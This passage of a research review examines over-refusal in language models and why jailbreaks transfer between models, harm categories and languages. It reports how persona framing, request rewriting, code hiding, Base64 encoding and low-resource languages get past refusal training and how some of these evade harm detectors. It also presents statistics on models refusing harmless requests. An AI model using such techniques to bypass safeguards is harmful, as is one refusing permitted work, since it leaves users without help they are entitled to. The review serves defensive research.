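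In *THINK BEFORE REFUSAL*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) told chat models to explain each request step by step before answering it. This raised the share of safe XSTest prompts that the models answered from 52% to 68% for Gemma 7B and from 84% to 94% for Llama-2-7B. Both still answered at most 1% of the harmful prompts. The models could therefore recognise many of the requests as harmless, but did not use this ability when they replied immediately. They may have misjudged the requests at first and corrected themselves while explaining them, or started refusing before their assessment could affect the reply.

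Si and colleagues also trained base models on 1,800 ordinary examples and 200 refusals. Llama-2-70B answered 96% of the safe XSTest prompts when each training refusal began with a short reflection on the request, written by GPT-4, and 64% when none did. The smaller Llama-2-7B, trained without reflections, refused to explain how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. When half of the training refusals included reflections, it advised against killing the process and suggested restarting the computer. When all of them did, it identified the request as a programming question and answered it.

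### Refusal triggers

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests the explanation about wording most directly. A harmful training example contains many harmless parts. One example in the paper asks how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal sensitive documents from an office. Filing cabinets, documents and offices are harmless, and so is asking for an explanation. A model that learns to refuse the whole example may also learn to associate these parts with refusal.

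Xue and colleagues call such harmless cues refusal triggers. To extract them, they had GPT-4o list the harmless events in a harmful request, then write a safe request that kept them. If GPT-4o wouldn't answer the new request, they tried again. For the filing-cabinet example, GPT-4o wrote a request for the steps to access a filing cabinet and retrieve documents legally and securely.

GPT-4o then reworded each trigger at three levels. Level 1 kept the same content in different words. Level 2 could drop one element, which in this example was the word "legally". Level 3 could drop several, which here left a question about how to obtain documents safely in an office.

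The team trained models on harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with answers, minimising

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{harmful}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{harmless}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight given to the refusals. They used a version of Llama 3 that someone had already retrained not to refuse, and the ordinary chat version of Llama 2. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the models refused these shares of the triggers and rewordings:

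| Version of the request | Llama 3 before | Llama 3 after | Llama 2 before | Llama 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original trigger | 3.6% | 71.4% | 22.2% | 66.9% |
| Level 1: same content | 3.2% | 70.6% | 16.6% | 66.1% |
| Level 2: one element may go | 3.2% | 64.3% | 14.9% | 62.3% |
| Level 3: several may go | 2.0% | 45.4% | 3.2% | 31.7% |

Refusals fell as the rewordings moved away from the training examples, but changing only the words hardly reduced them. The models therefore seem to have linked refusal to the situation itself, such as getting documents out of an office cabinet, and not just to memorised phrases.

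The Llama 3 results are easier to interpret than the Llama 2 results. Llama 2 already refused the original triggers more often than the level 3 versions before this training, and that earlier difference accounts for 19 of the 35 percentage points between them afterwards. When training included no harmless requests ($\alpha = 1$), Llama 3 refused at least 96% of every version. This result is weak evidence about triggers, because a model trained only on refusals may refuse almost anything.

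Xue and colleagues also compared activations, using Llama 2 trained with $\alpha = 1$ and ordinary user questions from a set called Koala. For each question, they found the 5, 10, 15 or 20 triggers with the most similar activations at the last token, measured by cosine similarity averaged over layers 15 and up. Refused questions were closer to the triggers than answered questions were.

But this could happen even if wording had no effect. The model refused about 95% of the triggers, and activations at the end of a prompt reflect whether the model is about to refuse, so any two refused requests should have somewhat similar activations there. It would be better to measure similarity at the end of the user's instruction, or to check whether refused questions are closer to triggers than to other refused requests.

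### Training on matched harmless requests

If triggers cause over-refusal, training the model to answer them should reduce it. Xue and colleagues compared two sets of harmless training examples: about 22,000 everyday instructions from Alpaca, and only 248 requests built from the triggers. The results for the Llama 3 model were:

| Measure | Before safety training | With about 22,000 everyday requests | With 248 matched requests |
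|---|---|---|---|
| Refused ordinary user questions (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Refused school maths problems | 0.0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Refused database coding tasks | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Refused the hard subset of OR-Bench | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Answered harmful requests (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The matched requests worked much better, although there were only about one-ninetieth as many of them. They did not remove the side effect, since refusals stayed above their starting level on most tests. The model also answered a slightly larger number of harmful requests.

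A follow-up experiment supports the idea that similarity to the harmful examples is what matters. When the team built the harmless training set from level 3 rewordings instead of the original triggers, refusals on Koala rose from 21.1% to 60.3%, about as bad as with Alpaca.

The refused maths problems are harder to explain with triggers, because a sum about apples has little in common with a request about burglary. A simpler explanation is that the model learned to tell the two training sets apart. Alpaca instructions differ from harmful requests in many ways, including style, so a model can succeed in training by answering whatever looks like Alpaca and refusing everything else. Matched requests prevent this because each differs from its harmful counterpart mainly in being harmless. Park and colleagues for the same reason used matched prompt pairs to find harm directions.

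Depending on the training method, poorly chosen harmless data can make a model refuse nearly all requests or only nearly all those that sound dangerous. When Xue and colleagues trained the same Llama 3 model with rewards instead of example replies, using Alpaca as the harmless data, it refused none of the maths problems but 98.5% of the hard subset of OR-Bench. Replacing Alpaca with matched requests lowered the OR-Bench figure to 57.1%.

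### The same text in different tasks

The task in a request can matter as much as its subject. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct five tasks: sentiment analysis, translation, answering questions from a supplied text, rephrasing and decoding ciphers. Some of the texts were alarming, such as a question about how to kill a person. The researchers counted any refusal of a harmless task as an over-refusal, whatever the text contained. Classifying the sentiment of the question about killing is harmless, but some people might object to translating a question about making chlorine gas.

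At each layer, Maskey and colleagues compared the usual refusal direction, $r$, with an over-refusal direction, $v$, which separates refused harmless requests from answered ones. Joad and colleagues had compared the same kinds of direction in one check. The cosine between $r$ and $v$ was 0.41 at layer 17. At layer 12, the activations formed clear clusters by task, with a silhouette score of 0.45. Refused harmless requests lay inside the cluster for their own task, close to answered requests, rather than grouping with refused harmful ones. Maskey and colleagues conclude that over-refusal has a different geometry from correct refusal and that it varies by task.

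This result is partly inevitable because every translation request used the same template, so a refused one would still look like a translation request. A probe could identify the task with 80% accuracy at the first layer.

The shared baseline also makes the cosine of 0.41 hard to interpret, as in the earlier triangle example, except that here the two directions need not be equally long. If the over-refused requests were no closer than the answered ones to the harmful refusals, geometry would give

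$$\cos(v, r) = \frac{|v|}{2|r|}$$

This is only 0.1 if $v$ is a fifth as long as $r$. Maskey and colleagues describe the over-refusal directions as short, so 0.41 may mean that over-refused requests move some way towards the harmful refusals. The data included only 48 over-refusals, all in sentiment analysis and translation, so $v$ may partly separate these two tasks from the other three.

Another probe told over-refusals and correct refusals apart almost perfectly from the first layer. Maskey and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups of texts came from different datasets and used different words, so the probe may have detected which dataset each text came from.

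Changing the activations gives stronger evidence. Removing the harmful-refusal direction reduced over-refusals from 55% to 25%, but it also reduced correct refusals from 65% to 20%. The same direction therefore partly controls both kinds of refusal, and Joad and colleagues' experiments show similar overlap among other kinds. Steering designed for each task removed all the over-refusals and reduced correct refusals only to 30%. So the task matters, but the general direction also has a substantial effect.

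In a test with more tasks, Llama refused 36.7% of harmless translation requests and 24.0% of requests for keywords, but only 1.6% of requests to label parts of speech and 0.5% of requests to shuffle the words of a text. Alarming words alone can't explain these differences, because Llama could refuse one task and complete another on the same text.

However, the geometry seems largely specific to Llama. On the larger set of tasks, the cosine between the two refusal directions was 0.67 in Llama and 0.90 in Gemma-3-4B. In Llama, a single direction captured 46.9% of the over-refusal directions for different tasks, compared with 79.7% for refusals of harmful requests. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 74.6% and 78.9%, so over-refusal was almost as uniform across tasks as refusal of harmful requests.

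Jordan found a related effect in the newer commercial models. Jordan took 265 benchmark requests that the models had refused, all for something usable such as instructions or code, and rewrote them as requests to explain the same topic. The models consistently answered 263 of the rewritten requests. Those refusals therefore depended on what the reply would let someone do, not on the topic alone. Some of the original requests were controversial, so some of the refusals may have been justified.

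### When neither refusing nor answering is right

Someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts is not asking for help with anything harmful. Refusing to engage could leave them without support, but an ordinary answer may be careless or wrong. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) studied how eight models responded to social media posts about suicide and self-harm, including 1,504 posts from a Reddit support forum.

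Phi-4-mini failed to engage with 21% to 28% of posts, depending on the dataset, and Llama-3.1-8B with 10% to 19%, counting replies that only referred the person elsewhere. Most of the other models almost never refused. But when a second model checked the replies to the Reddit posts for 29 possible problems, including ignoring the disclosure and giving inaccurate information, it flagged between 18% and 64% of replies, depending on the model.

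To find out why models refused, Goel and colleagues computed a direction from ordinary harmful and harmless instructions, leaving out any about suicide or self-harm. It still predicted which posts Llama would refuse, with AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93. They then changed the activations while Phi-4-mini replied to a set of Reddit posts chosen to include all those it had refused:

| Condition | Did not engage | Named the suicide risk | Had at least one flagged problem |
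|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 35.3% | 49.8% | 44.7% |
| Refusal direction removed | 18.6% | 38.4% | 71.4% |
| Guidance from clinicians | 1.7% | 100.0% | 2.9% |
| Guidance, with its effect on the refusal direction reversed | 10.5% | 99.8% | 3.7% |

Removing the refusal direction made the model engage more, but its replies got worse. In Llama, removing it nearly eliminated refusals but raised the share of replies with problems from 48.2% to 71.9%. Telling Llama that a post expressed suicidal thoughts had a similar effect.

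The clinicians' guidance explained how to acknowledge distress, check immediate safety and direct someone to support. It improved the replies even when the researchers restored part of the tendency to refuse, so most of the improvement didn't come from a weaker tendency to refuse. Some of it may come from how the replies were tested, because the test's list of problems covered several things that the guidance asked for.

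These results are consistent with the model treating suicide as a dangerous topic without distinguishing disclosures from requests for methods. But they don't show that the model represented the posts as harmful, since a direction of this kind could represent either harmfulness or refusal. If Phi-4-mini does group disclosures with requests for methods, a finer category would help it distinguish them, but it would still need to learn how to respond.

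### Whether models can predict their refusals

A model should be able to predict its refusals if they follow its own assessment of requests. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) asked four models whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, then gave them the same requests in new conversations. The requests covered ten topics and five levels of harm, and each had two paraphrases.

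Overall accuracy ranged from 80.0% for Llama 3.1 405B to 95.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For requests that a model refused only some of the time, it ranged from 56% to 79%. This drop doesn't necessarily mean that the models lack self-knowledge, because inconsistent behavior is harder to predict. If a model refuses one of three versions of a request and answers the other two, always predicting an answer would be right only 67% of the time.

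Gondil also reports that almost no request had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%. This is mostly because three attempts at a request can only give rates of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so the gap is weak evidence for Gondil's suggestion that models rarely face real ambiguity.

To separate a model's ability to predict refusals from its general tendency to expect them, Gondil used two measures from signal detection theory:

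$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

$H$ is the share of actual refusals that the model predicted, $F$ is the share of answered requests for which it wrongly predicted a refusal, and $z$ converts a share into standard deviations of a normal curve. Llama had $d' = 3.29$ and $c = -0.86$. These values imply that it predicted about 99% of its refusals, but also wrongly predicted a refusal for about 22% of the requests it answered. Its predictions separated refused requests from answered ones well, but leaned too far toward refusal.

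Claude Sonnet 4 made the same kind of mistake. It wrongly predicted a refusal 60 times and wrongly predicted an answer only 3 times. Its errors were most common on requests labelled "likely harmful", not on those labelled "borderline", which it almost always answered. A model's predictions can therefore differ from its behavior, but these two models mostly answered requests they had predicted they would refuse, which is the opposite of over-refusal.

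How accurately models predicted their own behaviour depended on the topic, though not in the same way for every model. Claude models were almost perfect for hate speech and less accurate for weapons, while GPT-5.2 was only 82.2% accurate for hate speech. Gondil suggests that predictions are better where a model represents a harm category more explicitly. The study did not look at activations, and clearer training rules for a topic could also improve predictions.

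### How much the grouping of harms explains

Harm categories help predict where over-refusals occur. At least some models refuse many more harmless requests about biology and self-harm than about privacy. But this may reflect developers' policies more than how models group harms. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97.2% of a set of biology prompts, while Mistral Large 3 refused 0.6% of the same set, and their internal categories seem unlikely to differ that much.

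A shared harm component could explain why political refusal training made Qwen3-8B refuse so many XSTest prompts. But Xue and colleagues' model came to refuse even maths problems, which shouldn't activate any idea of harm. This suggests that when over-refusal spreads widely after training, the cause may instead be harmless training data that differ too much from the harmful data. Before attributing over-refusal to a shared harm component, researchers should therefore check that the model still answers harmless requests on unrelated subjects.

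Within a topic, wording and task seem to matter more than the category of harm. Llama refused 0.5% of harmless requests to shuffle a text and 6.5% of harmless requests to draft a message from it, although the potential harm was the same. Xue and colleagues' models often refused requests like opening a filing cabinet legally because they resembled training examples about theft. The grouping of harms is therefore probably a minor cause of individual over-refusals in small open models. For the largest commercial models, the only evidence is behavioural, and it suggests that field and framing both have large effects.

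No study has measured these causes together. Researchers could do so by writing harmless requests that combine every harm category with several wordings and several tasks, then fitting

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + \text{category} + \text{wording} + \text{task}$$

where $p$ is the probability of refusal and $b$ is the model's general tendency to refuse. The sizes of the three terms would show how much each one contributes. Activations could then show whether the category term reflects the model's own grouping. If it does, a wrongly refused question about killing weeds should have a larger component along the residual for violence than an answered one does, and removing that residual should make the model answer.

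## Why jailbreaks transfer between models and request types

Jailbreaks get models to answer requests they should refuse, and a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) cites early prompts that researchers had optimised on two open models. These prompts also succeeded more than 85% of the time on GPT-3.5 and more than 45% on GPT-4 and the first Claude model.

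Researchers usually use "transfer" to mean that an attack that works on one model also works on another. Attacks can also transfer between harm categories, as when a framing that works for requests about fraud also works for requests about burglary. Defences can transfer too, when training against one class of attack protects against a different class.

What we should expect depends on what the model relies on when it refuses:

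| The model relies on | An attack that works for one harm category | An attack that works on one model | A defence against one class of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| a shared harm signal | works for all, by hiding what the harms have in common | works on models that represent harm similarly | covers other attacks that hide the same signal |
| separate category signals | works mainly for related categories | works on models with similar categories | may cover only some categories |
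| a shared refusal control | works for all, even if the model still recognises the harm | works on models that learned to refuse in similar ways | covers other attacks that weaken refusal, but may miss those that hide harm |

A shared harm signal and a shared refusal control lead to the same prediction about harm categories. To tell these two explanations apart, researchers have to check whether the model's activations still mark the request as harmful when a jailbreak succeeds.

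### From one model to another

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 attacks to 313 harmful requests and sampled ten replies from each model to each of the 10,329 prompts. A judge model scored every reply from 0 to 1 for how much it helped with the harmful request. A prompt's strength on a model is the average of its ten scores, and the prompt succeeds if the highest is at least 0.5.

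To measure how similar two models are, they recorded activations for 10,000 ordinary prompts, about 80% of the way through each model's layers. For each prompt, they listed the 100 other prompts with the closest activations. They then compared the two models' lists:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{neighbour pairs found in both models}}{\text{neighbour pairs found in either model}}$$

If a prompt's three nearest neighbours are A, B and C in one model and B, C and D in the other, the similarity for that prompt is 2/4, or 0.5. With lists of 100, a similarity of 0.5 means the models share about 67 neighbours per prompt.

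For each pair of models, Angell and colleagues calculated how well an attack's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Strength was never a poor predictor when the models were very similar, and it was sometimes a good one when they were dissimilar, so similarity may be sufficient for transfer but doesn't seem necessary. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

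The study has fewer independent results than its 380 model pairs suggest. It counts each pair in both directions, but the similarity is the same either way and the researchers averaged the predictions, so only 190 pairs are distinct. The tighter relationship among models with at least 14 billion parameters rests on just 15 pairs, because only six models are that large, and three of those are 70-billion-parameter Llamas. Models from one family often share training data and safety methods, which could explain both their similar activations and their shared weaknesses.

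Angell and colleagues therefore tried to make models more similar. In three experiments, they trained a student model to imitate a teacher model's answers to 52,000 ordinary instructions. To preserve the student's safety training, they added its own refusals of harmful requests, but none of the teacher's replies to such requests. The largest increase in similarity was from 0.28 to 0.42 (about 44 to about 59 shared neighbours). After the training, attacks that were strong on the student succeeded more on the teacher than before.

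This is better evidence that similarity causes transfer, but it isn't conclusive. The extra refusals may have made the student harder to attack, so that only unusually powerful attacks still counted as strong on it, and those would work better on any model. Training the same student on a different teacher's answers would test this. If similarity causes transfer, transfer to the first teacher should rise less.

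The similarity measure uses no harmful prompts, so it doesn't show that models group harmful requests in similar ways. It does suggest that models with similar internal representations of ordinary text tend to share weaknesses.

Two models can group requests in similar ways without using the same internal directions. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that text attacks transfer between language models, while attacks made of numbers fed directly into one model did not work on others of the same width. If one of two maps of a city is rotated, both still show the same neighbouring streets, but coordinates from one lead to the wrong place on the other. Similarly, two models could both have a general harm direction, but it could point a different way in each.

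A recent experiment with small models suggests that chance also matters. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, used 25 pretraining datasets, with three separate pretraining runs on each. They gave every resulting model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time. This produced 150 models of 1 billion parameters. They then measured how often each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, and how closely these rates matched between models:

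| What the two models share | Correlation between their answer rates | Chance that a prompt that reliably breaks one also reliably breaks the other |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same pretraining data, but a different run | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

The researchers corrected the correlations for the noise of sampling only 20 replies per prompt. The automatic judge missed many refusals, but models from the same run also matched more closely in the researchers' own labels for four models.

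These models share many weaknesses, since even those trained on different data had a correlation of 0.779. Some prompts are probably harder to refuse, and the models also had similar safety training. But when two models were trained on the same data in separate runs, the same attack template worked best on both only 27% of the time.

We might expect two runs on the same data to produce more similar representations than two runs on different data. If so, it's hard to explain by general similarity alone why the difference between 0.811 and 0.779 is so small. Which jailbreaks work may depend on finer details than lists of nearest neighbours show. Chang and colleagues' largest models had 1 billion parameters, so it's unclear how much of this applies to commercial models.

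### From one harm category to another

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, compared harm categories directly. They gave eight open-weight models 24 harmful requests in each of 11 categories, first plainly and then under 11 attacks. The models included small ones such as Qwen 2.5 7B and much larger ones such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The share of unsafe replies changed as follows:

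| Harm category | Plain request | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06% | 16.05% |
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% |
| Sex-related crimes | 7.29% | 16.87% |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% |
| Defamation | 11.46% | 19.74% |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.85% | 20.45% |
| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% |
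| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% |

Rates differed between categories by almost 19 percentage points for plain requests, but by only 8 under attack. The class of attack mattered more than the category, with average rates ranging from 12.0% to 35.7%. Role-play and template attacks were the most effective. This suggests that attacks mostly bypass something the categories share, which could be a harm signal or a refusal control.

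Errors by the automatic judges could also make the categories look alike. On a set of human-labelled replies, the judges wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. At that rate, they would have flagged about 37.9% of the benchmark replies even if all of them had been safe. They flagged only 18.65% of replies under attack, so their error rate there must have been lower, but we don't know how much lower. If they wrongly flagged a similar share of replies in every category, real differences would be harder to see.

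The remaining differences follow a pattern, with all six categories about sex, violence or self-harm having lower rates under attack than the other five. This partly resembles the clusters that Li and colleagues found in the wording of refusals, where sexual and violent harms were separate from non-violent misuse and intellectual property. It fits less well with the category residuals that Park and colleagues measured in smaller models. Hate and adult content had the strongest residuals, so models should still detect these harms fairly well when an attack hides the general harm signal. Sexual content had a slightly below-average rate under attack, but hate had the second-highest.

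*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) sorted 520 harmful requests by category, varied the state in which models received them, and found larger differences. Models still blocked 67% of requests about terrorist content and 60% of those about child endangerment, but only 12% of those about malicious software. Separate signals for each category could produce these differences, but so could heavier training against the most serious harms.

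What counts as a successful jailbreak also depends on the type of harm. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that help with a harmful activity may need to be correct and practical to count, while for harassment the text itself can be the harm. The same can be true for hate, defamation, privacy and intellectual property, four of the five categories with the highest rates under attack in Maple and colleagues' benchmark. The scoring rules could therefore explain part of the pattern without any difference in how models represent these harms.

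### From one class of attack to another

A defence should carry over between classes of attack if the attacks change the same signal. *HARC* tested this by measuring the harmfulness and refusal signals at the two positions that Zhao and colleagues had identified. In Llama-3.1-8B, three classes of successful attack left different traces:

| Class of attack | Harmfulness signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Both signals during the reply |
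|---|---|---|---|
| Persona framing | high | low | high |
| Rewriting the request | below the level for harmless prompts | high | high |
| Hiding the request in code | low | low | moderate |

Persona framing seems to prevent refusal without removing the model's internal signal that the request is harmful. Rewriting seems to delay that signal until the model is writing the answer. A detector such as Latent Guard, which relies on the signal, should therefore catch persona framing more easily than rewriting.

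Rewriting attacks succeeded even though the refusal signal was high. If that signal controlled the decision, the model should have refused. The table shows layer 27 of 32, where the harmfulness and refusal directions were clearly separate, but the model may make much of its decision earlier, which could explain the mismatch. The pattern was also less clear in Qwen2.5-7B, where both persona framing and rewriting left moderate to high levels of both signals.

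The researchers then trained models to activate both signals on harmful requests. For each harmful prompt, the training penalty was

$$L = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

where $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ measure how closely the activations match the two directions, and $m$ is the target level. If $m$ were 0.5, a prompt with $p_{\text{harm}} = 0.6$ and $p_{\text{ref}} = 0.1$ would have a penalty of 0.4, and training would raise the refusal signal. A similar penalty applied to the first 32 tokens of the reply. For harmless requests, training pushed both signals down. It also included ordinary refusal examples and a term that kept the model's answers to harmless requests close to the original ones.

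The researchers compared this method with ordinary refusal training on the same data. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Measure | Original model | Ordinary refusal training | Training both signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting attacks that succeeded | 47.0% | 4.7% | 6.0% |
| Persuasion attacks that succeeded | 65.5% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| Fiction attacks that succeeded | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
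| Code attacks that succeeded | 35.0% | 45.5% | 29.0% |
| Refused safe XSTest prompts | 10.9% | 23.9% | 3.5% |

Protection carried over to three classes of attack but barely to code attacks. *HARC* attributes this to code attacks activating neither signal strongly in the prompt, which leaves the training little to strengthen. This explanation is plausible and suggests that training the link between recognition and refusal helps only when the model recognises some harm.

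However, ordinary refusal training worked about as well against rewriting and persuasion, so most of that protection didn't depend on coupling the signals. The new method's clearest advantage was that it refused fewer harmless requests, but even that may come from the term that preserved harmless answers, which ordinary training lacked.

Other evidence suggests that many successful attacks weaken a model's recognition of harm. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier findings that attacks change the harmfulness representation in different ways and often make harmful prompts look more like harmless ones. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to detect harmful prompts from a model's attention patterns. They applied it to 100 harmful requests written as jailbreaks, 27 of which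 succeeded on Llama-3.1-8B. The classifier usually gave the successful attacks lower harm scores than the failed ones, with an AUROC of 0.220.

A filter that blocked prompts with high harm scores stopped only 14.8% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, compared with 42.5% of those that would have failed anyway. At the threshold used, it also wrongly blocked 5.7% of harmless prompts.

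Luo and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether an attack would succeed instead of whether the request was harmful, and it reached an AUROC of 0.930. It still reached 0.875 on a family of attacks left out of its training, so this defence carried over between related attacks, all of which put the request inside some kind of template. On a more varied collection of jailbreaks, the AUROC fell to 0.725, and Luo and colleagues cite earlier work in which such classifiers did worse than chance on families absent from their training data.

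### Languages with little training data

Translating a harmful request keeps its meaning but changes how well the model knows the language. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with plentiful web text, such as English and Chinese, but 43.9% in six languages with little, such as Swahili and Khmer. They refused 9.8% of harmless requests in those six languages, so they weren't refusing at random.

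Aziz and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from the ten languages with the most text and applied it to the others. It separated harmful from harmless requests with AUROCs above 0.85 in most languages, including some where the model rarely refused, but harmful requests in the languages with little text scored lower on it. Adding the direction to the activations restored many of the refusals, though a larger addition was needed in these languages.

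A model could separate harmful requests from harmless ones and still answer both. Suppose it refuses when the harmfulness score is above 5. In English, harmful requests score 8 and harmless ones 2. In Swahili, harmful requests score 4 and harmless ones 0. The score separates harmful from harmless requests perfectly in both languages, but the model refuses only in English. Aziz and colleagues call this a failure to act, though we could also call it weak recognition, because the signal is smaller in Swahili.

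They then built a classifier to decide when to add or remove the direction, using 64 labelled examples from each language. Refusals of harmful requests in the six languages rose to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose only to 12.7%. The classifier had missed the harm in 93.7% of Gemma-2-9B's remaining failures. In 67.8% of Qwen2.5-7B's remaining failures, the classifier had detected the harm, but the model still didn't refuse after the direction was added.

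In some languages, models seem to fail even to recognize harm. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) translated 385 harmful requests and their matched harmless versions into 17 other languages. In languages with a moderately small amount of available text, probes usually still detected harm when the model answered, as Aziz and colleagues had found. But in Yoruba and Zulu, the probes' accuracy fell towards chance in the later layers of all three models. In Guaraní, harmful and harmless requests hardly formed separate groups at any layer.

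The two studies disagree about Yoruba, although both tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Aziz and colleagues found that harm was still detectable well above chance in middle-layer activations, while Ifebi and colleagues reported a decline in later layers. Ifebi and colleagues also used matched pairs, which gave probes less chance to rely on topic or style.

A model that doesn't recognise harm in Yoruba may also not understand the request well enough to help with it. Llama answered every harmful request in Yoruba under plain translation, but Ifebi and colleagues counted any reply that wasn't a refusal as a success. They excluded very short replies and replies in the wrong language, but a fluent reply could still have been useless.

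In the larger commercial models of 2025, the rate of unsafe replies to plain harmful requests varied little between languages. According to *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025), GPT-4o's rate ranged from 3.0% to 8.0% across ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu. Under one attack, however, its rate was 5.0% in Turkish and 82.0% in Bengali.

Jailbreaks can succeed more often in English than in another language. In *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026), attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 18.1% of the time in English and 11.2% in Mexican Spanish, while Claude's rates were almost identical in the two languages. The researchers suggest that safety-trained models may respond differently to English styles of persuasion. The study examined only the models' replies, so it can't show whether the attacks hid the harm from the models.

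## How refusal training spreads to requests it did not cover

Developers write most refusal training examples as ordinary chat messages, usually in English, but users also send requests in Swahili, in code, or through software that lets the model act for them. In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt called this problem mismatched generalization and argued that it is one of the main reasons jailbreaks work. Pretraining uses a much wider range of text than safety training, so the model learns abilities that its safety training didn't cover.

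Wei and colleagues' best-known example uses Base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 had learned to read Base64 and answered harmful requests written in it. The same attack failed on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, apparently because it couldn't follow such requests well enough. Wei and colleagues therefore expected that scale alone would not make more capable models safe, since each new ability could open a new gap in refusal training.

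GPT-4o rarely gives unsafe replies to plain harmful requests in ten languages, which suggests that some of these gaps have since narrowed. But tool use has opened new ones.

Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse English chat requests for phishing emails. The training could spread in several ways:

| Where the training spreads | Example of a test |
|---|---|
| New requests in the trained category | a phone script for posing as someone's bank |
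| A category left out of training | a request for ransomware |
| A new language or format | the phishing request in Latvian or in Base64 |
| From answering to acting | an instruction to send the phishing email from a connected account |

Training a model on a small number of refusals is often enough to make it refuse new requests in the same categories. After training on Kim and Kim's 256 refusals, a model refused nearly all of the requests in AdvBench. But Bianchi and colleagues' comparison of questions and instructions suggests that even a change of grammar can limit the spread.

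A recent result from Anthropic's fellowship programme is more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Each agent worked on one failure at a time, so these tests measured whether improvements spread within one kind of failure and provide little evidence about whether they spread to other kinds.

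### What a shared harm component predicts

A simple model shows how far refusals should spread between harm categories. Suppose a language model refuses whenever the score $w \cdot x$ passes a threshold, where $x$ is the request's activation. Training on category $a$ moves $w$ a short way along that category's harmfulness direction:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \eta\, v_a$$

The gap in score between a harmful request in category $b$ and its harmless twin then grows by $\eta\, v_a \cdot v_b$. If each direction consists of a shared harm component $g$ and a perpendicular residual $r$, as in the earlier section on harm categories, then

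$$\frac{\text{gain in an untrained category}}{\text{gain in the trained category}} = \frac{|g|^2}{|g|^2 + |r|^2}$$

This is the cosine between the two categories' directions. In the earlier example, fraud was (4, 3, 0), self-harm (4, 0, 3) and economic harm (4, 3, 1). With $\eta = 0.2$, training on fraud raises the score for fraud by 5, self-harm by 3.2 and economic harm by 5. Refusals spread to every category, but most to related ones. A harmless question about killing weeds may have a small harm component, such as (2, 0, 0). Its score rises by 1.6, which may be enough to cause an over-refusal.

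Training on several categories at once should help the ones left out. If the training moves $w$ along the average direction of $n$ unrelated categories, their residuals partly cancel and the ratio becomes

$$\frac{|g|^2}{|g|^2 + |r|^2/n}$$

With the same numbers, an untrained category gets 64% of the trained gain when $n = 1$, 84% when $n = 3$ and 94% when $n = 9$. Real training changes weights in many layers, so these figures are only a rough guide. They suggest that refusal training should spread at least a little to every category, more between similar categories, and more from broad training sets than from narrow ones.

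### Training that leaves categories out

The political refusal experiment in the first section is close to a direct test of whether refusal training spreads to requests it did not cover. López-Ávila and colleagues' training almost eliminated Qwen3-8B's unsafe answers to general harmful requests too. The collections of general requests may include some political ones, but those can't explain such a large improvement.

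Oddly, the untrained categories seem to have ended up safer than the trained one, since the model still didn't refuse about 15% of political requests. The simple model can explain this if the other harmful requests started closer to the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 5, political requests start at 1 and other harmful requests start at 4. If training adds 5 to political requests and only 3.2 to the others, they end at 6 and 7.2. The other harms probably did start much nearer the threshold, because before the training Qwen3-8B refused fewer than 10% of political requests but already gave safe answers to about three quarters of the general harmful ones.

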